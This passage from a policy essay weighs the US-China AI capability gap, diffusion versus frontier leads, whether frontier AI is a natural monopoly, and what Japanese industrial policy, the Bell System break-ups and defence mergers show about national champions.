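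The gap between the models is wider on longer tasks. In July, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Kimi reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5, but Kimi finished the whole attack in one of its 10 attempts.

Other measurements suggest that the gap has nearly gone. Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7 per cent in spring 2026, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that in October Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 3 per cent on a set of tests called LiveBench, where DeepSeek's best model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4. These figures are consistent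 with the ones in months, because a difference of a few points can represent half a year of progress when the best models all score highly on a test. The percentage gap is larger on harder tests. On an index from the firm Artificial Analysis, the leading American model scores 65 points and the leading Chinese one 47, according to Tom's Hardware.

Even a gap in months depends on how it is measured. Developers release models every few months, so a Chinese model rarely matches an American one exactly in capability. The gap looks longer if the Chinese model is compared with a slightly weaker American model, and shorter if it is compared with a slightly stronger one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth trend to each country's models and measure how many months apart the trends are, as CAISI did. Six to eight months seems the best estimate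 for 2026.

Chinese developers keep up partly by copying techniques that American companies have already proved, training on American models' outputs and reading published research. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that without this they would be about 13 to 14 months behind instead of six to seven. Nobody could stop all of it, but if the estimate is roughly right, better protection of models and secrets could widen the lead by several months without the government favouring any company.

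### Spreading AI through the economy and armed forces

A country wins the contest over diffusion if its firms, hospitals, ministries and armed forces use AI more widely and to better effect than its rivals' do. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, gave this view its main theoretical support in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Many earlier scholars had held that countries rise by dominating a few new, fast-growing industries. Ding argues that general-purpose technologies, such as steam power, electricity and computers, work differently:

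1. A general-purpose technology has uses in almost every industry and keeps improving for decades, but users gain little until they change their equipment, training and ways of working to suit it.
2. These changes are slow, so the large gains in productivity arrive long after the invention.
3. In the meantime knowledge of the invention crosses borders, and the country that made it first cannot keep it to itself.
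4. The advantage goes to the country that adopts it most widely. That depends less on a few brilliant scientists than on large numbers of ordinary engineers, and on close links between those who study the technology and those who use it.
5. Wide adoption raises productivity across the whole economy for a long time, and economic strength of this kind eventually supports military strength.

One of his cases is the United States between about 1870 and 1914, when it overtook Britain as the leading industrial power. Germany had stronger science than the United States, was the most impressive innovator in chemicals, and dominated the world market for synthetic dyes. But American manufacturers adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts on a scale that nobody in Europe matched, first for guns and then for sewing machines, bicycles and cars. Technical schools and the new land-grant colleges trained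 the mechanical engineers they needed, and common standards for screws and other parts helped methods spread between factories.

If AI follows this pattern, a lead of seven months hardly matters. A hospital that takes three years to reorganise its records around AI will finish at about the same time whether it starts with the newest model or one seven months older. *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (Klaassen and McDonald, 2026) cites Ding's book and argues that in manufacturing, logistics, health care and finance, a model close to the frontier can deliver most of the benefit. It reports that only 40 per cent of American and European firms have built AI into their work.

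Armed forces have the same difficulty. Approving a model for classified American military use can take more than a year, according to Graylin. Graylin cites reports that officers planned recent operations against Iran with a version of Claude that was 20 months old. If those reports are right, the Pentagon's delay was longer than the largest gap Epoch has measured between the United States and China.

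By contrast, a seven-month lead could determine whether a country gains a decisive advantage. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months might be enough once AI speeds up AI research. Sacks, quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". Each month matters more as the technology advances faster. If AI doubled the pace of research, a country seven months behind would lack what would take 14 months to develop at today's pace.

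This is also the best reply to Ding. In his cases, the benefits of an invention were delayed because people had to learn new skills and rebuild factories. An AI that improves AI has its first important use inside the company that built it, so the gains could begin before thousands of other firms adopted it. Each model could also help build the next before rivals had copied the last. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes frontier developers as already in the early stages of using their models this way.

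So far, the gap between the countries gives little sign that the old pattern has broken. It averaged seven months from 2023 to 2025 and was about the same in autumn 2026. If it does reach nine months, tighter controls on chips and distillation would explain the change at least as well as self-improving AI. But when everyone is speeding up, the gap in capability can grow even if the gap in months stays the same, and Ding's evidence from a handful of industrial revolutions cannot rule out that AI will behave differently. Even a developer that pulled far ahead would still need other people's chips, power stations and factories.

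AI can spread widely through a country with only a few developers, as long as they compete on price. The thousands of companies that fit AI into particular kinds of work matter most. Judging by Ding's cases, a win might last for decades.

### China's three priorities

Chinese policy fits Ding's theory better than it fits a race to superintelligence. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want AI to strengthen a wide range of industries and services, and are not aiming at artificial general intelligence. He divides their effort into efficiency, adoption and physical machines.

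Chinese developers use scarce chips more efficiently by building models that use only some of their parameters for each piece of text, or that store parameters as less precise numbers, which take up less memory. They do this mostly because American export controls limit the chips they can buy and because they have much less money than American companies. Alibaba plans to spend a little over $53 billion on AI in three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, according to Chan.

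Adoption is more clearly the Chinese government's choice. Its "AI Plus" programme promotes AI in manufacturing, health care, education, research and public services. The State Council, China's cabinet, wants AI devices, agents and applications to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Rhodium Group calls these targets vague and hard to quantify.

Physical machines include robots, self-driving cars, delivery drones and phones that can operate apps for their owners. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) attributes China's advantage in these machines to cheap manufacturing and to supply chains that its makers of cars, phones and robots share. China's latest five-year plan and a new $138 billion state venture capital fund both make robotics a priority. One company, Unitree, says it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

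Some Chinese companies want to reach the frontier. Zhipu's founder repeated that aim to his staff in July 2026, and Rhodium Group reports that leading Chinese developers name the shortage of computing power as a main obstacle. If chips became plentiful, Chinese priorities might become more like American ones.

It is harder to say how well the policy is working. Klaassen and McDonald think China may be years ahead in deployment, citing its 18 fully automated port terminals and its industrial robots, which outnumber those in the rest of the world. But these are signs of automation in general, and many such machines would work without recent AI models. Qian warns that outsiders often mistake the Chinese government's ambitions for achievements and assume that a few examples represent the whole country. The chip shortage will also slow adoption, because agents that carry out long tasks need a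 lot of computing power every time someone uses them.

### Holding the larger market

Who leads the world market depends on whether one measures use or revenue. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and Airbnb's customer service relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, according to Brookings. But most of those downloads are free. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10 per cent of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, 80,000 Hours reports.

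A lead in models might not last long. In 2025 the most popular model among users of Cursor, a coding tool, changed nearly every month, according to Graylin. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) fears that Chinese open-weight models could be harder to displace. It compares them to the network equipment that Huawei and ZTE sold to small American carriers, which has taken years and billions of dollars to remove. The comparison fits chips and networks better than models, since a company can replace a downloaded file more easily than a radio mast. But it fits models better once a firm has adapted a Chinese one and built it into its products, and the committee finds that much of this use is hard to track.

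The committee also calls open-weight distribution a deliberate Chinese strategy, while Graylin thinks it arose from competition, because Alibaba wanted cloud customers and DeepSeek wanted researchers. Both could be true if the state is backing a practice that companies began for their own reasons.

Whatever its origin, the practice exposes a weakness that American champions would be unlikely to fix. The House Homeland Security Committee finds that the United States lacks an open-weight model that matches China's on price and performance. Chan told Congress that the leading American developers make their money from closed models and have less reason to offer an open one. The country needs more kinds of sellers to win customers who want a cheap model they can run themselves.

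### Who would have won

This leaves open whether the winner would be the US government, American companies or democracies as a group. Their interests diverged in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its Mythos and Fable models. Officials had learned that users could get around Fable's safeguards and reach the more dangerous abilities of Mythos. The department lifted the order less than three weeks later, according to Prospect's *Trump’s Anthropic spat has made the case for AI sovereignty* (2026).

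The US government got the control it wanted over who could use a dangerous system. Its concern was reasonable, and a government that could not act in such a case would be hard to trust with the technology. But an American company lost its foreign customers overnight, and people in allied countries lost a tool they had begun to rely on. Rhodium Group reports a backlash among companies and middle-sized powers, which now see closed American models as something Washington can take away.

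Allies depend on American companies for much more than models. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet control 85 per cent of Canada's cloud computing, and American companies hold close to 70 per cent in most countries, according to figures from the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project that Prospect cites. Having more American suppliers would protect an ally against high prices or one company's failure, but not against an order from Washington, which binds all of them.

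Open-weight models can protect allies from losing access, because nobody can revoke a copy that a ministry runs on its own machines. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so restricting American AI to keep it out of the wrong hands could push allies towards Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that these models may behave in ways that ordinary tests do not detect, but an ally may still prefer them to an American service that could stop without notice.

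Allies also contribute to the American lead. Nvidia's chips depend on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machinery, and two South Korean companies supply about 85 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory, which advanced AI chips need. Rhodium Group concludes that the United States cannot match China's scale alone and that only a coalition can. If premise 1 is about democracies, winning has to include secure access for the countries that contribute to the lead, and a few American champions under Washington's control would not provide it. If premise 1 is about American power, the champions might serve that goal well, but Canada, France and South Korea would have much less reason to support them.

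The four meanings of winning lend very different amounts of support to the case for a few firms:

| Meaning of winning | How long a win might last | Companies it needs | Support for backing a few firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive strategic advantage | Until rivals catch up, unless the winner stops them | One, though nobody knows which | Strong, if such an advantage is possible |
| Lead in model capability | Months for one company, years for a country | A few developers that compete | Partial: few firms, but no need to shield them |
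| Faster diffusion | Decades, if Ding's cases are a guide | Thousands of users and competing suppliers | Weak |
| Larger market share | Short for models, longer for chips and networks | Many kinds of seller, including open-weight developers | Weak |

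## Whether only a few firms can build the most capable AI

A few competing developers would be enough to keep a national lead in capability. Premise 3 is the stronger claim that a country cannot have more than a few. According to the OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026), 47 developers were working on language models in April 2026, up from nine in January 2024. But very few of them have ever made the best model in the world. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) places only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI at the very front.

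Economics explains fairly well why only a few firms can build the most capable AI, but it is much less clear whether the number has to stay small or which firms have to be among them.

### Why size helps

ITIF points out that among technology companies in general, the biggest seller has the lowest average cost, and this applies strongly to AI. Korinek and Vipra (2024) explain in *Concentrating Intelligence* that training a model is the expensive part. Adapting it to a particular job costs much less, and answering one more question costs very little. The same model can also check computer code and plan a holiday, so the company does not need to train a new one for each task.

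The cost of training the most capable models has risen fast. GPT-4 cost OpenAI more than $100 million to train, and Goldstein and Salib cite speculation that GPT-5 cost closer to $1 billion. Korinek and Vipra report that over 15 years, leading developers increased the compute in their models by a factor of about 4.1 a year and their spending on it by a factor of about 3.1 a year. If spending kept growing at that rate, a developer that spent $1 billion on one model would spend nearly $30 billion on another three years later. This growth has to slow at some point, because no industry can grow faster than the whole economy forever.

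The largest technology companies can afford such sums. The five biggest in the United States spent $400 billion on capital investments in 2025, and the OECD cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. After the first-quarter results, Tom's Hardware put the 2026 plans of just four of them at about $725 billion. Much of this money pays for running existing models and for ordinary cloud services, so the totals are far higher than the cost of one frontier model. Still, the scale of spending has grown greatly since about 2023, when Microsoft had reportedly spent $1.2 billion on a supercomputer for OpenAI's models.

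A newcomer with money still needs chips, electricity and a data centre. Nvidia had 90 per cent of the 2023 market for graphics processors, the chips most developers use, and the three largest cloud providers had 74 per cent of the world's cloud market, according to figures the OECD cites. Cloud shares are only a rough guide to who owns AI compute, since Meta and xAI run large data centres for their own use. But given these shares, a new developer will probably rent from a company that also sells AI. Google, for example, competes with Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

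Researchers are scarce too. It takes years to learn how to build a frontier model, and Korinek and Vipra note that the people who know how prefer employers with plenty of compute and good colleagues. A newcomer has to pay them extra to move. The share of new AI PhD graduates who went into industry rose from 21 per cent in 2004 to 73 per cent in 2022, which leaves fewer to teach the next generation. But researchers can also weaken a firm's lead by leaving, because they take what they know with them, as former OpenAI employees did when they founded Anthropic.

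A popular model earns revenue that helps pay for the next one. The model can also help build its successor, which Korinek and Vipra call an intelligence feedback loop. Google said in 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code. If the loop were strong enough, one company could gain a permanent lead. That depends on whether further progress gets harder faster than the models get better at research, and nobody knows which will happen. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 43 plays of a game about an AI race, several teams often reached transformative AI together. The rules and the players' habits could easily have produced that result, so it is weak evidence about real companies.

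Goldstein and Salib think user data matters little now, though many people once expected it to work in the same way, with more customers supplying more conversations to train on. Since late 2024 developers have relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises hard problems in virtual environments and learns from the attempts that succeed. These environments require engineers to build them and compute to run them, so the change helps companies with few users much more than companies with little money.

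### Whether frontier AI is a natural monopoly

A natural monopoly is an industry in which one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. Economists write the condition, which they call subadditivity, as

C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂), where Q = Q₁ + Q₂.

Here C is the cost of production, Q is the total quantity buyers want, and Q₁ and Q₂ are the parts of Q that two firms would each make. The condition has to hold however the two firms divide the market.

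Suppose a model costs F to train and c for each answer it gives. One firm can supply Q answers for F + cQ, while two firms that each train their own model would together spend 2F + cQ, so one firm is always cheaper by F. On this simple account, every level of AI capability is a natural monopoly, and so is almost any computer program. Vipra and Korinek (2023) reasoned similarly in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*. They saw a strong tendency towards natural monopoly at the frontier, and noted that a single producer would avoid duplicate training costs but gain a great deal of market power.

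Goldstein and Salib reply that high fixed costs are not enough. If a factory is already working at full capacity, a second firm may be able to build the next one as cheaply as the first firm could. Their better argument is that training a model costs much less than running it. They put the cost of training a leading model at about $1 billion and the cost of running it for OpenAI's customers at about $5 billion, against expected revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025. A second firm with its own model would therefore raise the cost of serving everybody from $6 billion to $7 billion, or 17 per cent, whereas a second railway beside the first would come much closer to doubling the cost. Customers might well accept a 17 per cent increase in return for a choice of supplier.

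Goldstein and Salib's estimate of $1 billion in fixed costs is probably too low. Frontier developers lose money, which Goldstein and Salib attribute mostly to spending on research and growth. But a company that stopped doing research would fall behind within months, so research is part of the cost of staying at the frontier. If the fixed cost were $5 billion, a second firm would raise the industry's total costs from $10 billion to $15 billion. The market would also support fewer companies. Revenue of $13 billion leaves $8 billion after running costs, which is enough for eight developers with fixed costs of $1 billion each, but only one with fixed costs of $5 billion. Competition would lower prices and reduce both numbers.

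The number of firms that can build the most capable AI therefore depends on whether the market grows faster than the cost of staying in it. Korinek and Vipra described rising training costs as "a growing force towards natural monopoly", offset by the growth of the market, and could not tell which effect would be stronger. OpenAI's sales have kept up so far. The Business Times reported in August 2026 that its annualized revenue had passed $40 billion, about three times the 2025 figure.

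The OECD finds that AI agents use far more text per task than chatbots do. As their spread raises running costs relative to training costs, duplicated training becomes a smaller share of total costs, which weakens the case for a single supplier. But agents also need a lot of chips, which helps whoever owns the data centres.

Korinek and Vipra became less sure of the natural monopoly as rivals caught up with OpenAI. When they first wrote in September 2023, GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. OpenAI and Microsoft, which sold products that used OpenAI's models, took 69 per cent of spending on generative AI that year. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had produced models better than the original GPT-4. On a popular leaderboard where people judge two models' answers to the same request, OpenAI's best model had only a 57.7 per cent chance of beating the best from fourth-placed Anthropic.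 Korinek and Vipra then described "fierce competition", with prices that barely covered running costs.

Such competition could still end in monopoly. When companies sell nearly identical products, each has a reason to undercut the others until the price covers only the cost of one more sale. At that price, none of them can recover the cost of training. Korinek and Vipra compare AI with the internet platforms of the early 2000s, which lost money for years until most gave up and the survivors raised their profits. Some AI developers have already dropped out. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI as part of a $650 million licensing deal, and Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of staying in the race was an important reason for these deals.

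For now, frontier AI looks like an oligopoly, a market with a few sellers. The supply of the chips it uses is much closer to a monopoly, and backing OpenAI or Google as a developer would not change that.

### How newcomers caught up

The best-known challenge to premise 3 came from DeepSeek, a company founded by a Chinese hedge fund. In late 2024 it released V3, a model well ahead of GPT-4 and only slightly behind OpenAI's best at the time, and reported that training it had cost just over $5 million. In January 2025 it released R1, which reasons through problems step by step, and later reported that training R1 had cost $294,000.

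Both figures leave out much of the cost of building a company like DeepSeek. The $5 million covers V3's final training run, but not the research, trial runs and salaries that came before it. The $294,000 covers only the extra training that turned V3 into R1. Goldstein and Salib accept this objection but say it changes little, because the usual figure for GPT-4 also leaves out OpenAI's research, and because DeepSeek has published its methods, so anybody can now train a model as good as V3 for about $5 million. That is a fair answer for a company that wants to match V3, but a company that wants to do something nobody has done before will have to pay for its own research and failures.

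Part of DeepSeek's saving was also available to everyone. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given ability halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million in March 2023 would have cost about $16 million by December 2024. DeepSeek's reported cost was about a third of that, so it either beat the trend or counted fewer of its costs, and probably did both.

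Like DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot are far smaller than Google, and in 2026 both released open-weight models good enough for British government researchers to test them for dangerous cyber skills. The OECD tracks the "AI economic frontier", the models that offer the best performance at each price. The number of developers with a model on this frontier rose from two to eight in about three years, and most models stay there for only a few months. The price of using a model of given quality fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026.

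The economic frontier can include a cheap model that is only fairly good, however, while premise 3 is about the best model at any price. The lead among the best models also changes often. After GPT-4's year in front, no model held the top of Epoch AI's index for much more than three months. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and 17 months later it had one of the three best models on the leaderboard that Korinek and Vipra used. They conclude that the frontier is open to anyone "willing to spend the requisite amounts", but few people have as much to spend as Musk. Four companies keep overtaking one another, which is good evidence against monopoly, but the contest is still limited to those four.

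### Why following is cheaper than leading

Developers behind the frontier save money by copying what the leaders have already shown to work. If ChinaTalk is right, Chinese developers would be about twice as far behind without this copying.

Diminishing returns to training compute also help followers. A model's performance rises as a power law of its training compute, so each doubling of performance requires multiplying compute by the same factor. Goldstein and Salib say that factor is several orders of magnitude. If it is 1,000, performance grows roughly as compute to the power of 0.1, because 1,000 to that power is about 2. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would then reach about 79 per cent of the leader's performance.

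A slightly weaker model is good enough for many customers, but a small difference in reliability can matter a great deal on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time will finish a 50-step task without a mistake in 36 per cent of attempts, compared with only 8 per cent for a model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time. An army looking for flaws in an enemy's network would notice that difference, though someone who wants help with letters may never do so.

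In *Beyond Monoliths*, Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) propose that users should not rely on one giant model, but use software that sends each question to whichever of thousands of models is best at that kind of question. Smaller developers could then compete by being very good at one thing, such as law. Several of the researchers work at Martian, which sells this kind of software. The idea is sensible for ordinary work, where a small model often does just as well, but on a new and very hard problem the system can do no better than the models available to it.

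Followers also depend on the leaders' willingness to sell. If a developer kept its best model for its own staff or a few chosen partners, nobody else could train on its answers. The OECD warns that selective access to the most capable models could favour large incumbents. And the sooner rivals can match a new model, the less time its developer has to earn back the cost. Goldstein and Salib accept that a little market power may be useful for this reason, much as a patent rewards an inventor with a temporary monopoly. They advise governments to do nothing for now, even if AI companies gain such power. That would spare large developers from antitrust action but give them no public money.

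A large and growing number of companies can build very good AI, some of them on modest budgets. There is much weaker evidence that more than a few can advance the frontier at the same time. If premise 3 is only about advancing the frontier, it is roughly right for now.

### What four laboratories would gain by merging

If scale is so valuable, merging the leading laboratories might seem the obvious way to get further ahead. A simple calculation shows how much it could be worth. Four equal laboratories that pooled their compute would have four times as much as each had before. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that the compute used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year. The time t in which one laboratory would have reached the same size by itself is given by 5ᵗ = 4, so

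t = ln 4 / ln 5 ≈ 0.86 years,

or about ten months. The merged laboratory would gain those ten months only once. After that it would have to keep buying chips at the old rate just to stay ten months ahead of where it would have been.

Whether only a few firms can build the most capable AI depends on how fast compute grows. *AI Scaling Laws and Market Structure* (Korinek 2024) estimates that "effective" compute grows tenfold a year. This measure counts better training methods as well as additional chips, so it is probably a better guide to progress than the number of chips alone.

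| Growth in a year | Basis | What four times the compute is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times, including better methods | Korinek | 7 months |
| 5 times | Epoch AI | 10 months |
| 4.1 times | Korinek and Vipra | 12 months |
| 2 times | Illustration of slower growth | 24 months |

Even seven months would be a considerable gain, since the current American lead over China is about that long. A merger would save two years instead if money or electricity ran short and compute only doubled each year.

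The calculation leaves out several factors, most of which make a merger look worse. The leading laboratories don't have equal amounts of compute. If the largest already had half of the total, merging with the rest would only double its compute, a gain of about five months at Epoch's rate. Four sets of chips in different places are also not equivalent to one large cluster. Google trains on chips of its own design, and engineers would have to adapt its software before it could run on Nvidia's chips. If legal work, security checks and disputes over who was in charge took six months, they would use up more than half of the ten-month gain.

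A merger could also lead to fewer discoveries. Suppose that four independent laboratories each have a 30 per cent chance of finding an important new method in a given year. The chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 per cent. A merged laboratory could run four separate teams, but its managers would be tempted to put everyone on the approach they liked best. If they chose badly, no other laboratory would be trying a different one.

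On the other hand, each laboratory has methods that the others lack. If combining them made training twice as efficient, the merged laboratory would gain about five more months at Epoch's rate. It could also stop training four very similar models and use the chips for something else. Outsiders can't easily judge how these effects would balance, because the laboratories keep their best methods secret. But the extra compute alone is not a good enough reason to merge.

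### Why a few places do not belong to particular firms

There is decent evidence that only a few firms can build the most capable AI. It doesn't follow that those firms must be OpenAI, Google or whoever else leads today, and the industry's history gives reason to doubt it.

Goldstein and Salib write that in 2017 Google looked like the obvious future monopolist. Its researchers had just invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and it had more money and computers than almost anybody. According to Brookings' *DeepSeek is not a good reason for Big Tech to become more powerful* (2025), Google engineers later built a chatbot more than two years before ChatGPT appeared, but managers held it back. One theory is that they feared it would hurt Google's search business. Brookings also points out that DeepSeek was not among the Chinese government's chosen favourites, which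 included Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba.

The start-ups still depended on large companies. OpenAI needed Microsoft's money, and Korinek and Vipra observe that Microsoft had considerable leverage over it as its only cloud provider. Large companies may therefore be necessary as investors and cloud providers even when they don't make the breakthrough themselves. This gives governments a reason to care whether newcomers can get chips and capital on fair terms, which is different from choosing which firm wins.

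Even a true natural monopoly would not call for a national champion. The usual remedy is to regulate the company like an electricity supplier, with limits on its prices and a duty to serve everyone on equal terms. Vipra and Korinek suggested such rules in 2023, when they thought monopoly was likely, and also wanted regulators to stop the leader from shutting out newcomers. A champion receives protection from competition without those duties. If the US government had given Google such protection in 2017, OpenAI, then a two-year-old non-profit, would have had to compete for researchers and chips against a company the government was determined to see win.

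## What the record of national champions and of competition shows

Governments have backed some companies and broken up others for most of a century, and economists have measured some of the results. These results bear on the economic half of premise 4, the claim that a country gets better technology by backing a few firms than by letting many compete. The evidence is indirect, because we can't observe how AI would have developed since 2017 if Google had been protected.

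### Why economists disagree about large firms

The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter made the best theoretical case for national champions in the 1940s. He argued that research is expensive and risky, and that a company in a very competitive market has little spare money for it and may see rivals copy the result before it earns anything. A large company with market power can afford the research and expect to keep the profits.

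Kenneth Arrow replied in 1962 that a monopolist also has less to gain from an invention than a newcomer does. Suppose a monopolist earns $10 billion a year from its present product and could earn $12 billion from a better one. Because the better product would replace the old one, it would add only $2 billion a year to the monopolist's earnings, but it would bring $12 billion a year to a newcomer that took over the market.

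*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) presents a model in which both men are right, but about different companies. In the model, a company tries harder to innovate when an invention would add more to its profit. For example, two developers with equally good products might each earn $3 billion a year if they compete gently, and one that pulled ahead would earn $8 billion, a gain of $5 billion. If they undercut each other fiercely, each might earn $1 billion, and one that pulled ahead might earn $7 billion, a gain of $6 billion. They try harder under fierce competition because it reduces the profit from staying level by more than it reduces the profit from pulling ahead.

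Fierce competition has the opposite effect on a third company that has fallen behind and earns nothing. Catching up would earn it only $1 billion a year, compared with $3 billion under gentle competition, so it tries less.

Competition also changes how many industries have evenly matched rivals. When competition is weak, lagging firms have good reason to catch up, so more industries have evenly matched rivals, and added competition pushes those rivals to innovate. When competition is strong, more industries have a leader and a laggard that is discouraged from innovating. Innovation therefore follows an upside-down U, rising with competition at first and later falling.

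Aghion and colleagues tested this on 311 companies listed in London, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. Their measure of competition, c, is 1 minus the industry's average profit margin after the cost of capital. The curve that fitted best was

n = A × exp(387.46c − 204.55c²),

where n is the number of weighted patents and A stands for everything else about the industry and the year. The curve peaks at c = 387.46 / (2 × 204.55) ≈ 0.947, an average margin of about 5 per cent. By the same formula, an industry with margins of 10 per cent would produce about 36 per cent fewer patents than one at the peak, and an industry with no margin at all about 44 per cent fewer.

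A successful invention can drive out rivals, so innovation can affect competition as well as result from it. Aghion and colleagues therefore also looked at changes in competition caused by government policy, such as Margaret Thatcher's privatisations and the European single market, and found a similar curve.

The model supports rivalry among the leading AI developers, since they are nearly level. The curve is harder to apply. Frontier developers lose money, which puts them above c = 1 and beyond the curve's right-hand end, where Schumpeter's worry should be strongest. But they fund research with investors' money, while most of the British companies had to rely on their profits. The curve is also based on margins and doesn't directly show how many companies an industry should have.

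### Japan's strong and weak industries

Porter and Sakakibara (2004), in *Competition in Japan*, found that policies limiting competition were most common in the industries where Japan did worst. Many observers had credited such policies for the country's economic growth of 6.5 per cent a year from 1955 to 1990. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) helped set output in several industries, the law allowed many cartels, and the competition authority started only six criminal prosecutions in 42 years.

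Sakakibara and Porter (2001), in *Competing At Home To Win Abroad*, tested whether domestic rivalry goes with export success, using data on 77 internationally traded products. For each product, they added up the yearly changes in the leading companies' shares of the Japanese market between 1973 and 1990, reasoning that shares shift when companies really compete. They compared these totals with Japan's share of world exports in 1991–93. Products with more rivalry at home had larger export shares, and those with more cartels had smaller ones.

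Cars are the best-known case. In the early 1960s MITI tried to gather the car makers into three groups, each specialising in a different kind of car. The companies refused, and several more entered the market, including Honda. Nine makers competed at home, and Japan became the world leader. In civil aircraft, the government succeeded in getting companies to work together. Every aircraft and engine project after 1953 was a collaboration in which the partners divided the work in advance, and in 1998 Japan had less than 1 per cent of world exports.

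The statistics can't prove that rivalry caused the success. Porter and Sakakibara cite research showing that the government's help went disproportionately to slow-growing industries, so some cartels may have been a response to weakness. A growing industry probably also attracts more competitors.

Japan protected some of its successful industries from foreign competition in their early years. It banned truck imports until 1961 and restricted imports and foreign investment in semiconductors until 1974. Its record is therefore much better evidence against shielding companies from domestic rivals than against shielding them from foreign ones. A government could, for example, keep Chinese AI out of sensitive systems and still let American developers compete for the contracts.

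Porter and Sakakibara also report that research consortia sponsored by the Japanese government made their members' research more productive when the members did not compete directly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are direct competitors, which is a bad sign for any plan to have them work together.

### What happened when the government opened up Bell

AT&T's telephone monopoly, the Bell System, is the best example of what Schumpeter had in mind. Its laboratory, Bell Labs, employed about 1 per cent of American scientists and engineers in 1950, and its inventions include the transistor, the solar cell and the laser.

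In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric, the subsidiary that made its equipment. The Defense Department considered AT&T vital to national defence and lobbied hard against a break-up. The 1956 settlement let AT&T keep Western Electric but required it to license all 7,820 of its existing patents free of charge and stay out of other industries.

In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) compared how often later inventors cited Bell's patents and similar patents from other companies. The settlement increased other companies' citations of Bell's patents by 17 per cent over the first five years. The increase was 32 per cent among start-ups and individual inventors and about 6 per cent among large, old companies. Bell built less on its own patents than before, but this drop was smaller than the increase elsewhere.

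The benefit did not reach telephone equipment, the industry the lawsuit was about. Bell's local companies bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so a rival could use the patents but had almost nobody to sell to. In the journal version, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) likewise find a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. The same could happen in AI if a newcomer could copy a leader's methods but had to rent chips and reach customers through a competitor's cloud.

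The government sued again in 1974. Defence officials again opposed the lawsuit, but this time AT&T agreed to a break-up, which took effect on 1 January 1984. Seven new regional companies took over the local lines and had to give all long-distance providers equal access to them. AT&T kept its long-distance service, Western Electric and Bell Labs.

*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compared fields in which Bell had been active with similar fields in which it had not. After the break-up, American inventors filed 19 per cent more patents a year in Bell's fields than they otherwise would have, with a margin of error from 7 to 31 per cent, and tried a wider range of technical approaches. Bell's own patents fell by 24 per cent, but the number of its most important ones did not fall. The number of companies making telephone equipment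 rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987.

A patent is only a rough sign of a useful invention, and companies sometimes patent more just because their lawyers advise it. But research spending in the industry rose too, and Watzinger and Schnitzer found a similar increase in patents of about 15 per cent after the government broke up Standard Oil in 1911. Two break-ups are a small sample, but nobody has better evidence on the effects of breaking up a dominant company.

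These results do not fully rebut ITIF's claim that the antitrust cases against AT&T let foreign companies take over telecoms equipment. Watzinger and Schnitzer counted patents by inventors living in the United States, while ITIF is concerned with who makes and sells the equipment. Western Electric's successor, Lucent, merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006, and no American company is now among the largest makers of mobile network equipment. The United States may well have gained inventions while losing a manufacturer. It is less clear that the break-up caused that loss, because Lucent got into serious trouble only after the telecoms bubble burst, some 17 years after the break-up.

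### What mergers did to defence

In 1993 the deputy defence secretary, William Perry, warned the heads of American defence companies that shrinking budgets could not support them all, and a wave of mergers followed. The number of prime contractors, the companies that deal directly with the Pentagon on major systems, fell from 51 to five, according to a summary of the Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022) in the U.S. Air Force's *DOD Report*. *The State of the Base* (2022), a law firm's newsletter, reports that the number of tactical missile suppliers fell from 13 in 1990 to three in 2020.

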